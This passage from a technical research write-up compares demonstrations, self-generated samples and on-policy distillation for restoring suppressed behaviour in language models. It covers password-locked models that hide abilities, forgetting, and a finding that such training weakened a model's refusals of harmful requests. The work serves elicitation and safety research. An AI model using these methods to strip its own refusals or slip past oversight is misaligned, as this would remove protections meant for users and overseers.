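| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −21.8% | 0.0% | +5.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −22.8% | +7.8% | +9.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −2.2% | +3.2% | +1.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −17.8% | +6.4% | +9.6% |

Masking the surprising tokens reduced the overall size of Llama 3's weight change on MBPP from 17.75 to 0.55, so those tokens had caused most of the change. Masking a random quarter of the tokens in Gemma's training data still left accuracy 15.6% below its starting point. The learning rate explains part of the harm, because training Llama 3 on unmasked human solutions at a rate 200 times lower raised its MBPP accuracy by 1.3%.

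Masking improbable tokens could hinder restoration in a suppressed model, because they may include the tokens that would restore the behaviour. Developers could avoid this by computing the probabilities with a copy of the model saved before the suppression, if they have one.

These studies measured accuracy on the task itself. Perplexity only weakly predicted how much mathematical ability models lost after training on another model's chat answers, so a source that teaches its own task efficiently may still weaken a model's other abilities.

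### What on-policy distillation saves

On-policy distillation is the closest equivalent of DAgger for language models. The student writes an answer, and a teacher model computes the probability of each token given the text before it. Training discourages tokens to which the student assigned a higher probability than the teacher did. The teacher doesn't have to write anything, but the developer needs its token probabilities, so a human expert can't be the teacher.

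Researchers at Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on another model's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. By extending the trend from the first stage, they estimated in October 2025 that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%.

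The additional fine-tuning takes an estimated 1.5 × 10²¹ operations for the student and 3.4 × 10²¹ for the teacher that writes the answers. On-policy distillation needed about 1.7 × 10²⁰ for both models together. That is about one-ninth of the computation for fine-tuning if the teacher's answers already exist, and about one-thirtieth if the developer has to generate them.

The 150 steps used about 77,000 prompts with four samples each, or roughly 300,000 answers by the student. The extrapolated alternative would need 1.6 million more answers by a teacher, about five times as many. Nobody ran that alternative, and the trend might not have continued. The two stages also used different teachers, with QwQ-32B writing the answers for fine-tuning and Qwen3-8B scoring the student's text. The student had learned from 400,000 outside examples before on-policy training began. Most importantly, it was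 learning from a teacher, and nobody had suppressed an ability in it.

In another experiment, which is closer to restoration, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning and then used the trained model to teach the original base model. The base model matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. A single prompt, with 5,120 answers by the student, was nearly enough to match the teacher. Evidently, a change made by reinforcement learning can pass between two closely related models in very few updates. Undoing such a change might be as quick, but the researchers did not test this.

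Results are weaker when the models are less closely matched. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) cites an earlier report that on-policy distillation on 5% of the data beat ordinary distillation on all of it. In the 2026 paper's own tests on questions about images, the saving in data was small and not robust, even with a reliable teacher.

One likely reason is that on-policy distillation moves the mismatch to the teacher, which now has to judge text it would not have written. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's guidance becomes unreliable when a student's long answer drifts from the teacher's usual text. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the strongest teacher tested on a small Qwen3 student was the least effective. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a teacher with lower benchmark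 scores taught better than a stronger one when its likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's.

*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) compared 17 teacher-student pairs, with models of 1.5 to 235 billion parameters, and found that continually sampling from the student as it changed helped only when the two models' likely tokens overlapped heavily. For the other pairs, reusing a single batch of answers, sampled from the student before training, gave better accuracy with less compute. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), which studied small students, accuracy stopped improving at a limit set by the student.

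### Demonstrations or samples: which costs less?

If a demonstration costs d and the developer needs m of them, outside data costs md. If generating and checking one sample costs s, a sample is good with probability p, and she needs k good ones, self-generated data costs about ks/p. Demonstrations are cheaper when

p < ks / (md)

Suppose, using invented prices, that an expert charges $100 per demonstration and four are enough, for a total of $400. Suppose also that the developer wants 64 good samples, and each sample costs 1 cent with an automatic check or $2 if a person has to read it.

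| p | Samples needed, on average | Cost with automatic check | Cost with a human reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1,280 | $12.80 | $2,560 |
| 0.001 | 64,000 | $640 | $128,000 |
| 0.00001 | 6.4 million | $64,000 | $12.8 million |

The four demonstrations are cheaper than sampling when p is below 0.0016 with an automatic check, or below 0.32 with a human reader, so the type of check can matter more than the expert's price. If unfamiliar wording meant the expert had to provide 40 demonstrations instead of four, the threshold with an automatic check would fall to 0.00016. These estimates somewhat overstate the cost of sampling, because p rises as the model trains on its first successes.

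Sampling can be slow even when the model succeeds fairly often. Sampling and filtering 32 answers per problem from Llama 3 8B took Wu and colleagues 16.8 GPU hours for MBPP and at least two days for MATH. Masking the existing human solutions took 4.5 minutes for MBPP and 7 minutes for MATH, but this doesn't count what people were paid to write them. The ninefold saving at Thinking Machines similarly doesn't count generating the teacher's answers.

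Deeper suppression increases the number of samples a model needs to produce a behaviour by itself far more than it increases the number of training updates needed with outside demonstrations. For a single token, raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.5 means raising its logit by about 4.6, if the other logits stay the same. Starting from one in 100 million, the logit has to rise by about 18.4. The gradient from a demonstration stays close to 1 in size for most of that rise, so the deeper suppression takes roughly four times as many updates. The model would need a million times as many samples to produce the token without help. A real behaviour depends on many tokens and shared weights, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a few expensive demonstrations are most worthwhile when the suppression is deep. That may often be the case when reinforcement learning has penalised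 a behaviour directly, although none of these comparisons included a model suppressed in that way.

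## Which kind of data does less damage to other abilities?

Training a model on answers it has just written usually damages its other abilities less than training it on another model's answers. This benefit is much less reliable when the model's own samples are older, and a low learning rate can make even outside answers nearly harmless. Most of this evidence comes from studies of teaching models new tasks, so applying it to suppressed behaviour requires some inference.

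### A larger model's answers, old samples and fresh ones

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time. The tasks were IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each trained model on the other two tasks, on MATH and on two safety benchmarks.

They compared three kinds of training. In SFT, the model learned from correct answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In Self-SFT, the model wrote five answers to each prompt before training began and learned from the correct ones. In GRPO, it wrote new answers at every training step. The table gives the results for the larger models in percentage points. A negative drop means the other abilities improved.

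| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

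The results for the smaller models show what changes when the model writes the examples itself. These figures are drops on the other tasks.

| Model and target task | 70B model's answers | Own initial answers | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
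| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

The models' own initial answers did less damage than the 70B model's in three of the six cases and more in the other three, so using a model's own answers did not reliably protect its other abilities.

Two of the Qwen models forgot little or nothing when trained on fresh samples of their own. Chen and colleagues had them write new answers at the start of every epoch, and continued until accuracy on the target task matched that of SFT on the 70B model's answers. In another test, SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run gave slightly smaller gains than GRPO itself and caused only slightly more forgetting. This suggests that stored answers can be fairly safe if they come from successive stages of a model's improvement.

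GRPO differs from SFT in other ways, so the researchers also tested it without some of its features. Removing the penalty for moving far from the initial model made little difference, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare the answers within a group. It caused drops of 7.7 points for Llama and 2.9 for Qwen on IFEval, and none on the other two tasks. With rewards of 0 and 1, the reward part of REINFORCE raises the probability of correct answers and ignores wrong ones, so it closely resembles rejection sampling with new samples at every step. Its results are good evidence that freshness matters. But REINFORCE also learned less than GRPO, gaining only 7.5 points on Countdown with Llama, so it may have caused less forgetting partly because it changed the model less.

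Some of the damage from SFT may come from demonstrations that leave out the reasoning. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, point out that the released Countdown demonstrations contain no reasoning. The model may have learned to answer everything without reasoning first.

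### Forward and reverse KL

Chen and colleagues explain the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in terms of KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The result depends on which distribution comes first. If π is the model and π\* is the policy it should learn, the two versions are

forward KL: KL(π\* ‖ π) = Σ π\*(y|x) log [π\*(y|x) / π(y|x)]

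reverse KL: KL(π ‖ π\*) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π\*(y|x)]

Forward KL is an average over the target's answers, so it becomes large when the model gives a low probability to answers the target often produces. The SFT loss equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the target π\*, which training can't change, so reducing the loss reduces the forward KL.

Reverse KL is an average over the model's own answers, and becomes large when the model writes things that the target would not. Suppose that reinforcement learning maximises the reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy π₀. The best possible policy is then

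π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Maximising this objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL to that policy.

Researchers call forward KL "mode-covering" because it pushes the model to cover every cluster of answers, or mode, in the target. They call reverse KL "mode-seeking" because a model can keep it fairly low by matching only one mode. Chen and colleagues found that SFT preserves old abilities less well, which is the opposite of what one would expect from these descriptions.

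They studied this with a toy model whose "answers" are single numbers. The target is a mixture of two bell curves. The curve centred at −3 has 75% of the probability and represents old knowledge, while the curve centred at 3.5 has the other 25% and represents the new task. Forgetting is the fall in overlap between the model and the old curve, as a fraction of that curve.

When the model was a single bell curve starting at −3.2, SFT did forget less. By the time the overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9, the overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL (SFT) and 0.70 under reverse KL. A single curve can't be in both places, so with either method the model had to lose most of its old knowledge to learn the new task.

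The ranking changed when the model had two curves, starting at −3.5 and 0.5. Under forward KL, the training samples all came from the new task. The model first stretched its second curve towards those samples and then moved probability away from the first curve, losing 0.12 of the old overlap. Under reverse KL, the second curve moved to the new task while the first stayed largely in place. Chen and colleagues think real language models are more like this version because they already have many modes.

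The toy model also shows limits to this advantage. The second curve started 3 units from its target, and when the researchers increased the distance to between 4 and 6 units, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too. Lowering the learning rate for forward KL prevented the severe forgetting, but the model then failed to learn the new task.

Reverse KL may suit restoring a suppressed behaviour, since the model already has a mode close to the one the developer wants. But the behaviour may have far too little probability for reinforcement learning to find it, whereas the second curve in the toy model holds a quarter of the probability.

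### Is a small change to the model enough?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a related explanation in *RL's Razor*. They argue that among the policies π that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on fresh samples tends to find one close to the original model π₀. They measure closeness by KL(π₀ ‖ π) and report, mostly from synthetic tasks, that this divergence indicates how much a model forgets.

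Chen and colleagues tested this on their two smaller models. GRPO produced smaller divergences and smaller drops than either kind of SFT, as *RL's Razor* would predict. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and drop was only moderate (0.52). When trained on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B diverged less from the original model with its own initial answers than with the 70B model's (39.3 against 48.4), but it forgot more.

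The Qwen model had a divergence of only 3.0 after Self-SFT on MMLU but lost 14.0 points elsewhere. The Llama model had a divergence of 4.1 after GRPO on MMLU and lost 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the mismatch could be noise. Still, a developer should not assume that a small divergence means other abilities are safe.

### Training on unfiltered samples of the model's own

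SFT can lower a model's scores even when the examples are sampled from the model itself. Researchers at Thinking Machines sampled answers from Qwen3-32B to a broad set of chat prompts and trained the same model on them without filtering or editing. Its instruction-following score fell at every practical learning rate. Reducing the learning rate during training eventually stopped the decline but did not restore the score.

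The gradients from unfiltered samples cancel out on average, but not necessarily within a finite batch. Suppose a model begins its answers equally often with "So" and "Thus". A batch of four answers will contain two of each only three-eighths of the time, and any other batch pushes the model towards whichever word is more common in it. After that update, the remaining samples come from a slightly different model than the one being trained. The researchers suggest that this gradually turns the data off-policy, and that errors then accumulate as they do when training on another model's answers.

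This may also help explain why Self-SFT caused so much forgetting. If accumulated noise causes the forgetting, a lower learning rate should reduce it, because noise builds up more slowly than updates that consistently point in one direction.

Mixing in a model's own answers can still reduce the damage from more harmful training data. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents alone, its IFEval score fell from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the mixture was chat answers written by Qwen3-8B itself, the score was 79%, although the model learned less from the documents. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B protected its chat abilities less well. This differs from de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment, where rewrites by a larger related model did about as little harm as the student's own. None of Thinking Machines' mixtures fully preserved the original score, not even one made entirely of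 the model's own chat answers.

### How much of the damage comes from the learning rate?

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated how much SFT makes models forget by choosing training settings that maximise performance on the new task alone. They repeated four of Chen and colleagues' experiments with the same outside answers, then lowered the learning rate by a factor of 5 or 10 and reduced the batch size from 128 to 16 or 32. In each cell of the table, the first number is the gain on the new task and the second is the average change on the other tasks.

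| Model and new task | SFT, high learning rate | SFT, low learning rate | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The lower settings removed most of the damage while preserving most of the gain, and on MMLU they increased the gain. GRPO still had slightly better retention on the 1B model. Joshi and colleagues seem to have adjusted the settings for SFT but not for GRPO in this comparison, which favours SFT.

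The original learning rate is somewhat unclear. Chen and colleagues' paper gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the larger models, but the training script they released uses 5 × 10⁻⁵. Joshi and colleagues followed the script and found similarly heavy forgetting. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, with smaller batches, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.6 points when trained on IFEval.

Chen and colleagues had also tested a lower learning rate. It reduced forgetting, but even after ten epochs the model did not reach the same accuracy on the target task. That test used the model's own initial answers, while Joshi and colleagues used the 70B model's. Smaller batches also allow more updates per epoch, which may have helped. Joshi and colleagues did not repeat the Self-SFT experiments, so their results do not show whether gentler training would make the model's old samples as safe as fresh ones.

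The researchers compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that uses the same demonstrations. In SDFT, the student generates its own answer to a problem. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student with a demonstration in its prompt, and it supplies probabilities for each token of the student's answer. The student learns to match those probabilities without the demonstration in its own prompt. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method on chemistry questions, tool use and US bar exam questions, and tested nine groups of existing abilities.

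SFT and SDFT performed about equally well on chemistry and tool use when the average loss on existing abilities was limited to three points. Under the same limit, SFT gained 7.3 points on the bar exam and SDFT gained 18.5. SFT could gain more, but only with a higher learning rate that did more damage. On-policy training therefore seems most useful when a task requires a large change to the model. SDFT also caused less forgetting than SFT at high learning rates, so a developer who can't test many settings has some reason to prefer it, though it takes about 1.9 times as much computation to train.

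Choosing settings only by performance on the new task was risky for both methods. On chemistry, it raised SFT's score by another 2.2 points but lowered its scores on other abilities by 7.1 points. The distance the weights had moved was not a useful warning sign of this damage. Testing only three abilities (MMLU, MATH and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine.

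Most of the damage appeared on tests that required the model to write a full response. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tests fell by roughly 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats to distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge the model still has but no longer expresses. Some of what these studies call forgetting may therefore be another case of suppression.

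### When the model teaches itself

Two studies reach conflicting conclusions about whether a related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), protects old abilities. In SDPO, the model attempts a problem and receives feedback, such as an error message from a failed program or a correct solution from another of its attempts. A copy of the model with this feedback in its prompt then acts as the teacher for every token of the original attempt.

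In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used SDPO to train Qwen3-8B on programming problems. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. The average score on tests of instruction following, chat and general knowledge fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO.

They also tried ordinary SFT on successful answers that the model had written with the feedback in its prompt, which made the answers on-model but not on-policy. Programming accuracy reached 42.7%, and the average on the other tests fell by 2.1 points to 41.4. The researchers conclude that on-policy training avoids catastrophic forgetting. But SFT caused only a small loss, and the methods differed by only one point on the other tests, so this is weak evidence that on-policy training is safer. It is better evidence that training a model on answers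 it wrote under a special prompt can do little harm to its other abilities.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found much more forgetting with SDPO. Training a model on mathematics using SDPO with a fixed teacher raised its score on competition problems from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. However, its score on a logic test fell from 81.6% to 74.5%, while the GRPO model scored 80.8%.

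The difference grew when the researchers trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, one after another. By the end, the SDPO model had fallen back to 34.4% in mathematics and scored 9.9% on tool use. Another version, in which the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, collapsed after the third task. The GRPO model finished above its starting level in every category.

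Both methods trained on the student's own fresh answers, so freshness can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues point to the training signal. GRPO gives each answer a single score, whereas SDPO gives every token its own target, including tokens that reflect habits of wording unrelated to correctness. If the teacher is a copy of the student, it can pick up those habits and reinforce them further.

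Both studies found that the teacher must not change too quickly. When Hübotter and colleagues used the current student as its own teacher without any smoothing, training eventually broke down. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues raised the average score from 65.3% to 71.8% by updating the teacher only every ten steps. The remaining disagreement may come from the tests. Hübotter and colleagues trained on one task and checked a few general abilities, while Wang and colleagues trained on several tasks in turn, so small losses had time to accumulate.

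### Practising old tasks with the model's own answers

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a model's own answers to preserve its old abilities while it learned new tasks from outside demonstrations. The model learned eight tasks in sequence, and after each one it answered prompts from earlier tasks. The researchers mixed a small number of the best answers into the training data for the next task.

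The researchers measured forgetting as the average change in accuracy on a task between when the model learned it and the end of the sequence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the change was −13.9 points without any practice on old tasks, −4.3 when they mixed in original answers equal to about 1% of the new data, and −2.3 when they mixed in the same number of the model's own best answers. Final accuracy was also higher with the model's own answers, at 65.5% compared with 62.6% for the original answers. The two other models showed similar improvements.

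Chen, Zhu and colleagues credit the on-policy distribution in their abstract, but one of their experiments suggests that filtering was at least as important. With ten times as much practice data, the change on old tasks was −0.7 using the model's best answers, −1.4 using the original answers and −3.5 using the model's worst answers. Bad answers can therefore do harm even when the model wrote them itself, though the experiment doesn't show how unfiltered samples would perform, because the researchers deliberately chose the worst. With this much practice data, the original answers also gave slightly higher final accuracy than the model's best ones, 66.1% against 65.9%.

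A developer who doesn't know the right answers can still filter the model's answers by keeping those it gave the highest average log-probability per token. This worked almost as well overall, but failed on one set of arithmetic questions, where the model was often confident and wrong.

SDFT caused less forgetting in the same experiment, with a change of −1.0. But its final accuracy was only 61.2%, mainly because the model never learned to summarise meetings well. A low forgetting score can therefore partly reflect a failure to learn.

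### Can correct answers cause forgetting through style alone?

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that they can in a simple classifier. Each question has two possible answers, and the classifier can express each one with any of M tokens, much as "4" and "four" mean the same thing. The teacher is always correct but prefers some tokens to others.

They split the weights for each token a into two parts:

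wₐ = α(answer that a expresses) + βₐ

The α part represents the answer, and βₐ represents a preference for one way of expressing it. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct token equally, so if β starts at zero, it stays there. SFT copies the teacher's preferences. Let u be the direction in the inputs that determines the right answer. At right angles to u, the first SFT update changes βₐ on average by

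(η/2) · (ρ(a) − 1/M) · μ

where η is the learning rate, ρ(a) is how often the teacher chooses token a when its answer is right, and μ is the average input of the new task. If the teacher has no preference, ρ(a) equals 1/M and the change is zero.

The preference can cause errors because the classifier outputs whichever token has the highest score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer scores 2.0 and the wrong one scores 1.5. If the classifier has learned to add 0.8 to one way of expressing the wrong answer, that token scores 2.3 and the classifier outputs it. Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can produce such errors on an old task that the classifier had learned perfectly, while reinforcement learning produces none. The proof requires a classifier that starts without any preferences and a teacher whose preferences are stronger for one answer than for the other.

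This fits the evidence that another model's reasoning style can damage mathematical ability. But a language model starts with many preferences of its own, and a classifier that outputs one token has no reasoning to disrupt. Style also doesn't seem to explain all the forgetting in language models. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points elsewhere after training on its own correct answers to MMLU questions, which gave it no new writing style to copy.

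### Applying these results to suppressed behaviour

Restoring a suppressed behaviour may do less damage than teaching a new task, because the model needs to change less. Locked models often recover after a few demonstrations, and brief training gives errors less time to accumulate. However, the password experiments repeated a single demonstration hundreds of times. None of the forgetting studies tested such repetition, so their results don't show how it would affect other abilities.

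The findings about learning rates probably carry over to suppressed behaviour, since they don't depend on whether the behaviour is new. A developer with good outside demonstrations could start with a low rate and test a few unrelated abilities before deciding that she needs samples from the model itself. A low rate may fail to restore deeply suppressed behaviour, and the bar exam results suggest that on-policy training would then have a clearer advantage.

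She should also check for behaviours that ought to stay suppressed. After Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on bar exam questions, its score on the test of refusing harmful requests fell from 77.2% to 65.2% with SFT and to 70.9% with SDFT, even with settings chosen to limit forgetting. Training that restores one behaviour could weaken refusals in the same way. Qwen2.5-7B had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may have shaped some of the refusals it lost. This is the closest these studies come to restoring behaviour suppressed by reinforcement learning, and it was unintended.

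## What is gained by combining the two?

Combining outside and self-generated data can make up for the main weakness of each. A model can't learn from its own successes if it almost never succeeds, and a few outside examples can make success more common. Outside examples can damage other abilities, and training based on the model's earlier behaviour can repair much of that damage. A developer can also have the model rewrite outside solutions in its own style before training it on them. Only one of the experiments on combined methods used password-locked models. In the others, researchers mostly taught ordinary models new tasks or repaired accidental damage.

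### Mediocre examples before reinforcement learning

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models to imitate Pythia-1B, then fine-tuned them on a few answers from Pythia-7B, which is better than Pythia-1B but still much worse than the hidden policy. When they went on to train these models with rewards, the models often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than with rewards alone.

The demonstrations probably help because rewards can only reinforce answers the model already sometimes writes. The demonstrations don't need to be very good, because the check later filters out bad answers. Training with rewards can also improve the model beyond what SFT alone can achieve with weak demonstrations.

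Greenblatt and colleagues advise stopping the initial fine-tuning earlier than accuracy on held-out problems would suggest. This may be because they measured accuracy on the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token, whereas reinforcement learning learns from varied samples. Further imitation of Pythia-7B could keep improving that answer while making excellent answers rarer among the samples. If so, a developer would do better to track how often at least one of, say, 64 samples succeeds, and to switch to reinforcement learning when that rate stops rising.

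Outside solutions can also serve as hints while the model is sampling, but the results are mixed. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on the harder problems in MATH. GRPO brought it to 45.7%, and a variant that used expert solutions during sampling brought it to 47.0%. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, used a smaller and harder set of 417 competition problems, each of which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in 32 attempts. GRPO with hints did consistently worse on new problems than GRPO without them. The researchers think the model learned to rely on the hints because so many of the training problems were too hard for it.

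### Repair from an earlier checkpoint

On-policy distillation can restore a behaviour if the developer has a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from before the behaviour faded. Thinking Machines tried this on Qwen3-8B after training on company documents had weakened its instruction following, which its developers had originally trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, with ordinary chat prompts that had nothing to do with the documents. The student, which is the model after the document training, writes an answer, and the teacher scores each token. A reinforcement learning update then makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely. The reward for token yₜ is

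rₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is +0.7. Averaged over the student's own answers, the reward is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so raising it through training brings the student closer to the teacher. The reward is zero once the two models agree.

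Because every token has its own reward, the training signal can show where an answer went wrong. In one example, a question asks how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, and the right answer is zero because they melt. A small Qwen model treated the question as arithmetic. A larger Qwen model, acting as the teacher, gave low probabilities to tokens that began mistaken lines of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier text.

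The table shows how the document training and the distillation changed the two scores.

| Model | Questions about the company | Instruction following (IFEval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation regained four of the six points of instruction following lost in the mixed training and raised the score on company questions by five points. However, the researchers applied it to the model that had lost six points, not to the one that had lost 40, so the experiment provides little evidence about repairing severe damage. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of repair on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT on new tasks. It restored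 some of the lost abilities but did not bring the model back to its original level.

A simpler repair is SFT on answers the model wrote before the damage. In 2026 experiments, training on about 320 such answers restored capability and brought back little of the behaviour that training on another model's answers had removed.

Both repairs need a checkpoint from before the suppression, or answers saved from it. A developer who still has the checkpoint can go back to it if the model has learned nothing worth keeping since. Distillation is useful when she wants to restore the old behaviour without losing the newer knowledge. An outside auditor will often have no such checkpoint.

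### Can distillation undo reinforcement learning?

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* provides the closest evidence. The researchers used on-policy distillation to train JustRL-1.5B, a model whose mathematical ability had improved through reinforcement learning, with its own checkpoint from before that training as the teacher. Its performance fell back almost exactly to the checkpoint's level. On-policy distillation can therefore reverse the effect of reinforcement learning on test scores. But here the reinforcement learning had improved an ability, and the researchers did not test whether behaviours it had suppressed came back.

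The student also lost all the score gains it had made through reinforcement learning. The distillation prompts were mathematics problems, the same subject as that training. At Thinking Machines, the prompts were unrelated to the company documents, which may be why the model kept its new knowledge of them. A developer could probably protect recent improvements by choosing prompts that call for the suppressed behaviour and avoid other subjects, although this is harder if the behaviour belongs to the subject that the later training improved.

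A close relative of the model might replace a missing checkpoint. When a 7B model from the same family served as the teacher, JustRL-1.5B fell to about the same level as it had with its own checkpoint. The 7B model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, but this did not help. The researchers conclude that the two teachers preferred nearly the same tokens when judging the student's text.

### When distillation needs outside answers first

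On-policy distillation can work poorly if the student and teacher write too differently. In another experiment from the same paper, the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the teacher was Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off. One version of the student had SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's answers, then on-policy distillation on about 30,000 other prompts. It performed substantially better than a version that skipped the SFT, and the gap lasted throughout the distillation.

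The researchers also compared the student's and teacher's most likely tokens at every point in the student's answers. When the student had SFT first, the overlap started much higher and changed smoothly during distillation, whereas without SFT it was unstable. This supports the idea that outside answers prepared the student to learn from the teacher's feedback. But the student with SFT also trained on 200,000 more answers, so some of its advantage may come from the extra training.

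Thinking Machines suggests that the first stage might matter because SFT can raise the probability of tokens the student hardly ever writes, whereas on-policy distillation mostly adjusts the probabilities of tokens the student already writes. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem in finding a first success, but the problem is less severe for distillation, which doesn't require a complete success. If a good answer needs ten unusual steps and the student takes each one with probability 0.1, it would get all ten right once in ten billion attempts. But it would take the first step in one attempt out of ten, and the teacher could reward that step immediately.

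Distillation also becomes less reliable as answers get longer. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* trained one student with six different limits on answer length. Limits of about 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best, while training with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable. The paper also tested having the teacher finish answers the student had started. This raised accuracy by 37 percentage points when the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only two when it took over after 16,000.

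### Learning from a copy that has the solution

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) uses outside demonstrations without training the model to reproduce them. The student model writes its own answers, and a copy of it with a demonstration in its prompt acts as the teacher. The prompt includes the demonstration as an example response, along with an instruction for the teacher to answer in its own way, including its reasoning.

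The method depends on how well the copy can use the demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task that requires choosing the right software tool for a request. The model solved 42% of the examples by itself and 100% with a demonstration in its prompt. In a sample of 50 of these answers, the reasoning was always valid. The assisted copy also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained by SFT did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

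Shenfeld and colleagues show that SDFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an implied reward. Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Anyone who knew the best policy could therefore work out the reward. The researchers assume that the assisted copy is close to this policy, which gives

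r(y) = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

where c is the demonstration. If an answer has a probability of 0.02 without the demonstration and 0.10 with it, its reward is about 1.6. The theory uses reverse KL, but in practice the researchers got better results with forward KL at each token, still on answers that the student had written.

SDFT did better than SFT in most tests. After training on facts about natural disasters in 2025, the SDFT model answered 89% of direct questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% for SFT. On questions that required the facts without asking for them directly, SDFT scored 98% and SFT scored 80%. Training on answers written in advance by the assisted copy was better than ordinary SFT but worse than SDFT, so the fresh samples contributed to the result.

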